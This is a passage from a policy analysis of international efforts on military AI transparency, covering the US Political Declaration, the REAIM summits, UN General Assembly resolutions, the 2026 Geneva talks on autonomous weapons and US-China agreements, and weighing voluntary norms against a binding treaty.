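| Incident reports | The time, place and damage | Which fault in the software caused it |
| Not firing first | Who fired, if there is a good recording | How often the software sees an attack that isn't there |
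| Marking | Whether the light is on | Whether it is true |
| Published test practice | Test ranges, staff and spending | Whether the current version passed |

The proposals near the top of the table resemble the 1972 agreement and have the best chance of lasting. Like process rules, they stay valid when the software changes. But they govern encounters between boats, so they don't address a race to the bottom in how navies test those boats. No earlier agreement let one military check the quality of another's tests. The nearest precedent is the speech about nuclear locks, in which the United States described a precaution and asked for no proof that the Soviet Union had copied it.

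Rules about behaviour could still improve testing indirectly. If a navy's boats kept breaking the passing rules, the navy would have to explain the violations to its rival every year, and its admirals would soon want to know why nobody had caught the fault in trials. This would work only if the two sides' boats met often in peacetime. It would do little for a missile's targeting software, which a rival might first see in action during a war.

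## International agreements and talks on military AI

Governments have agreed on very little about AI that a rival could check at sea. Since 2023 they have mostly endorsed voluntary texts on how a military should develop, test and use its own AI, and a few of these texts also encourage states to tell each other about their practices. Talks in Geneva could have led to a treaty on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 Russia refused to let formal negotiations begin.

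### The Political Declaration and the word "publish"

The US State Department issued the first version of the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023. It called on states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The final version, dated that November and reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), omits "publish" and says states should ensure that their armed forces "adopt and implement these principles". It also omits a clause on keeping people in control of nuclear weapons decisions.

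Dropping the word "publish" may not matter much, because the principles are now the declaration's own ten measures, which anyone can read. Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". This information could be more useful to a rival than another list of principles, because it could include how many weapons a military had reviewed or how it trained its operators. But each government decides what is appropriate, and could claim to have kept the promise after issuing a single press release.

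The ten measures resemble the Pentagon's own policies and include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, "appropriate and rigorous testing" throughout a system's life, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Under one measure, the owner of a system that keeps learning or updating should make sure, for example by monitoring it, that critical safety features have not degraded. The measure doesn't set how often to check or what standard the system must meet.

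The declaration had 45 endorsers in November 2023 and 54 by March 2024, but only four more states joined over the following year. In March 2024, the State Department held a first meeting for 161 participants from 60 countries. The endorsing states planned three working groups there, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The countries missing in early 2024 included Washington's two main rivals, China and Russia, as well as Brazil, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to TheBlaze.

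The Trump administration supported the declaration in 2025. In a submission to the UN that year, the United States cited its 58 endorsers with approval and described the group as a forum for practical talks between governments. It also wrote that making many of its military AI policies public "enhances international stability", which is the argument for publication. In the same submission, it called its approach "the gold standard for the rest of the world". That line could be cited as evidence for the view of Zhu and Su, the Tsinghua authors, that American rule-making is a bid for prestige.

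The 2025 submission predates Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09. There is no public sign that the administration has since withdrawn its support for the declaration or promoted it. In February 2026, the administration declined to endorse a similar text in Spain.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to bring together governments, companies and researchers. Each summit has produced a voluntary text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, gives the number of states that supported the first two texts, and Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the states that supported the third.

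| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Early news reports made the third result look worse than it was. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that about a third of the countries at the summit had agreed to the text on the last day. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40 endorsers among the 85 countries attending, and the Spanish list has since grown to 45, or just over half.

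The fall from more than 60 is still real, but it is weak evidence of what governments thought of the text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and lost momentum when it was delayed. Some observers think states turned away from REAIM because the UN now discusses military AI too. RSIS rejects that explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

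China sent a delegation to A Coruña but didn't endorse the declaration. Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, presented China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" there, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Spain's list of endorsing countries includes Pakistan but not its rival India.

### What the A Coruña text says about disclosure

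*Pathways to Action* contains the most detailed passage on openness in any of the summit texts. In it, REAIM invites states to share information on:

- their policies, principles and governance structures;
- their oversight arrangements;
- their methods for legal reviews of weapons;
- their methods for assessing risk.

The text also suggests joint seminars and table-top exercises, visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. A military that did all this would tell its rivals much more than most militaries do now.

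A state would be free to do much less. States take these steps "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and they share only "appropriate information" and only "where consistent with national security". They also need not publish what they share, since two ministries could exchange documents in private. That may suit a cautious government, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether any documents were being exchanged.

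The list of things to share omits test methods, the subject that matters most to a worried rival. One paragraph urges each state to test its systems robustly and limit each system to the uses it was tested for, and another recommends audit trails and incident reporting, but both concern what a state does at home. A government could still raise testing as one of the "good practices" to share, and the diplomats whom UNIDIR consulted in 2024 found the idea of publishing such practices quite acceptable.

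The drafters warn that fast advances in capability, "including Artificial General Intelligence", may outpace militaries' methods for checking that AI works. If that happens, even honestly shared test methods will reveal little about how well a military's AI works.

### The commission that wanted more

The first REAIM summit also led to a Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM), with a Dutch think tank, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, as its secretariat. The commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, five months before the A Coruña summit. RSIS compared the report's five core recommendations with what states then accepted.

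| Recommendation | In the A Coruña text? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that keep people responsible throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Agree a binding rule that people decide on any use of nuclear weapons | No |
| Set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue | No |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No |

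States took up the two recommendations that each government can carry out alone, but not the three that need joint action. This did not surprise RSIS. New forums cost money, and nuclear-armed states don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals. When the General Assembly passed a resolution in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

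The dialogue mechanism is the biggest loss for published guidance. A written rule such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves foreign readers with questions, and a permanent forum would have given rivals a regular chance to ask them. The REAIM summits could do some of this, but nobody had announced a fourth one when RSIS wrote. RSIS thinks another summit should work on how to carry out the three existing texts instead of producing more.

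### Resolutions at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General for a report. His report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), came out the following June and summarises states' voluntary submissions on the opportunities and dangers they saw.

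Collecting submissions is a mild form of transparency. China and Russia both contributed, so one document now includes their views and those of their rivals. But states choose what to submit, and most set out positions. The American submission does name some of the policies its forces follow, such as the Pentagon's directive on reporting possible violations of the law of war.

In 2025 the Netherlands presented a second resolution. Its delegate told the United Nations that the main new element was a proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with no fixed endpoint, and that 63 states had already co-sponsored the resolution. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. It voted against the 2025 one, as did Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

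In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and feared that the resolution would start down a path towards a "global governance regime". It said it still welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN.

That is a strong reaction to three days of talks and a written summary, but it has some basis, because talks on autonomous weapons also began informally and most governments taking part now want a treaty. The objection also extends beyond AI. The United Nations reported that at the same session, the United States, Israel and Ukraine cast the only votes against a resolution on transparency and confidence-building in outer space, which 173 states supported. The US administration believes its own published policies make the world more stable, but it evidently doesn't want the UN to organise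 the publishing.

Irma Argüello of the NPSGlobal Foundation, who spoke at the June 2026 exchanges, later expanded her remarks into a policy brief, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026). She argues that states can cooperate before they trust each other. Nuclear operators have long reviewed each other's safety practices without necessarily disclosing sensitive information. Militaries could do the same with procedures for legal review, testing and incident reporting, and move on to more sensitive subjects later. She writes that "the worst time to build communication channels is during a crisis", so she also wants states to name contact points for serious failures and near misses.

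Argüello also raises a problem that tends to be overlooked in the debate between great powers. Most states will buy military AI instead of building it, and the supplier may keep control of its updates. If a small navy publishes an accurate account of how its patrol boats behave, and the foreign manufacturer then changes their software remotely, the navy will have misled its neighbours without knowing it. To make its disclosures reliable, the navy needs a contract that requires the manufacturer to report changes and lets the navy audit them.

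The resolution instructed the UN's disarmament office to summarise the exchanges for the Assembly's autumn 2026 session. The Secretary-General's advisers on disarmament are devoting 2026 and 2027 to confidence-building measures and "enhancing transparency in a fragmented security landscape", according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

The Assembly also votes each year on autonomous weapons, separately from military AI as a whole. On 1 December 2025 it adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support seems to have held in the autumn of 2026, judging by *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. These majorities put political pressure on the holdouts, but the Assembly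 can't oblige any state to negotiate.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can agree protocols on particular weapons, but only by consensus. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. At its March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human judgment or control over such weapons, according to the Lieber Institute.

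Consensus is hard to reach even when nobody sets out to block it. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, the chance that none would object would be only 28 per cent. In Geneva, two of the strongest military powers objected.

On 4 September Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about whether the experts could finish their work (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). They reached agreement the next day, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A shared definition would also help with transparency, because states that report on their "autonomous weapons" should at least be counting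 the same things. But Magnus Løvold, who covered the talks for the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, describes the experts' report as heavily watered down.

The parties then met from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which could have authorised negotiations. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Russia held up the first day by disputing observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

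Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a group that wanted one within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank:

- By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
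- On Friday afternoon, the draft provided for a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During Friday night, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At around two on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
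- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report, covers the session at which states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Any single state will be able to block a binding version at that point too.

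Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and delegates said its chief negotiator had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to the Lieber Institute, US delegates have argued throughout the talks that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment where it matters, such as in telling soldiers from civilians. They have also argued that a fixed standard of control would put law-abiding forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders, operators and designers remain accountable whatever the machine does. Israel has long taken a similar position on existing law, and is missing from both the A Coruña list and the Political Declaration.

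The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to continue their discussions. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, but the AP's headline describes it more accurately. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" the outcome. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Those states argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

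The disputes Løvold describes were all about legal force, so the drafters are still free to address what states should disclose. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines, adopted in 1996, is a precedent because it requires the states that accept it to report every year on how they carry it out. A duty to describe procedures for reviewing and testing autonomous weapons would not restrict any weapon, so Russia and the United States would have less reason to veto it than to veto a prohibition. Both might still refuse on grounds of secrecy.

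### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement is probably sincere, because neither leader would gain by handing that decision to software. For the same reason, neither gave up much by making it. It includes no procedures that the other side could read and no way to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still filter the radar data that a president sees, for example. A year later, both governments were among the nuclear-armed states that declined to support the General Assembly's resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. They seem willing to state the principle to each other but not to have other countries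 build on it.

The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 go somewhat further. But "AI-related security incidents" could mean a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyber attack, and might not include an uncrewed boat ramming a coastguard vessel. If the two militaries are to use the channel, they will have to agree before a collision whether it covers such incidents and who answers the call.

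Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. Scholars from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have met for years in a track-two dialogue, which brings together experts and former officials who don't speak for their governments. In 2026, UNIDIR cited it as an example of good practice in building confidence. The comparison of American and Chinese definitions came from this kind of work, as did Kahl's suggestion that the two militaries exchange their testing principles. The participants can't commit their governments to these ideas, but officials will have them as a starting point for the new dialogue.

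### The efforts compared

| Effort | What states disclose | Who takes part | Who stays out or objects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Their commitment, and "appropriate" information on how they carry it out | 58 states by March 2025 | China, Russia, India and Israel, among others | In place, with little visible American promotion |
| REAIM | Policies, oversight, and methods for legal and risk reviews, if security allows | 45 states for the 2026 text | The United States and China | Three texts, and an uncertain future |
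| General Assembly on military AI | Whatever they choose to submit | All UN members | The United States and Russia voted no in 2025 | Informal exchanges held in June |
| CCW | Not settled | 128 parties | Russia and the United States resist binding rules | Drafting continues to 2028 |
| US-China channel | AI-related security incidents, to each other | Two states | Not open to others | Agreed, with details unclear |

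*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, found that international work on the subject grew in breadth and depth during 2025. But the United States and China have pulled back, and neither now endorses the REAIM texts that both once supported. The additional meetings have produced very little information about how either country tests its AI.

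### Voluntary norms or a binding treaty

The United States favors voluntary norms partly because the technology changes so fast. In its 2025 submission, it argues that more uses will become appropriate as engineers improve AI, and that a vague new legal standard such as "meaningful human control" could forbid systems that militaries have used for decades. One of its examples is the homing missile, which may find its target after launch with no further help from the person who fired it. Better-aimed weapons can also kill fewer civilians, so a badly drafted ban could lead to more deaths. These are reasonable objections to a fixed limit on autonomy, but they are much weaker as objections to a duty to report.

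States can also adopt voluntary texts without waiting for Russia. If the two militaries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, a frank exchange of test procedures might be enough for them to cooperate.

Voluntary texts are weak because states can leave them easily. China after 2023 and the United States after 2024 simply didn't sign the next document, and neither had to renounce anything. The wording is also so loose that a state can endorse a text and publish nothing without breaking a promise. The Lieber Institute article, which is broadly sympathetic to the American position, describes how a flexible standard can weaken in a long war. It cites accounts from Gaza in which Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target that an AI system had proposed, although a human approved every one of those strikes.

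A treaty could make a military's failure to publish much more informative than it is now. Suppose a treaty required a yearly report on test procedures, and 95 per cent of careful states and 70 per cent of careless ones filed it. A rival that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that a state was careful would lower its estimate to 14 per cent if no report arrived. A report would change the estimate less, since a careless state can file one too, but officials who have to sign it every year may at least ask their own testers what to put in it.

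A legal duty to report would not ensure that the reports were true, because no treaty text can solve the problem of verifying software. States could also leave the treaty, as the United States and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty.

The treaty's supporters also have to decide which states they want in it. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem must now work outside the CCW, so that no single government has a veto. More than 100 states did this with landmines in 1997 and quickly agreed on a ban, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably follow the same pattern. It could stigmatise the worst systems and bind the many states that will import them, which would do a good deal to protect civilians in those countries' wars. At first, it would do little to reduce the danger that the Pentagon and the Chinese military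 each cut their trials short for fear of the other.

There is some reason to fear that confidence-building will replace a treaty, since Washington has offered voluntary norms as the alternative to binding ones. But voluntary measures and a treaty can contain the same provisions. The expert group has two years to draft an instrument whose legal status is unsettled, and it could take the A Coruña list, add test methods, and set an annual deadline for states to report. Governments could start sending reports even if the instrument turned out to be voluntary, and if it became a protocol, states would already have a reporting form that some of them knew how to fill in.
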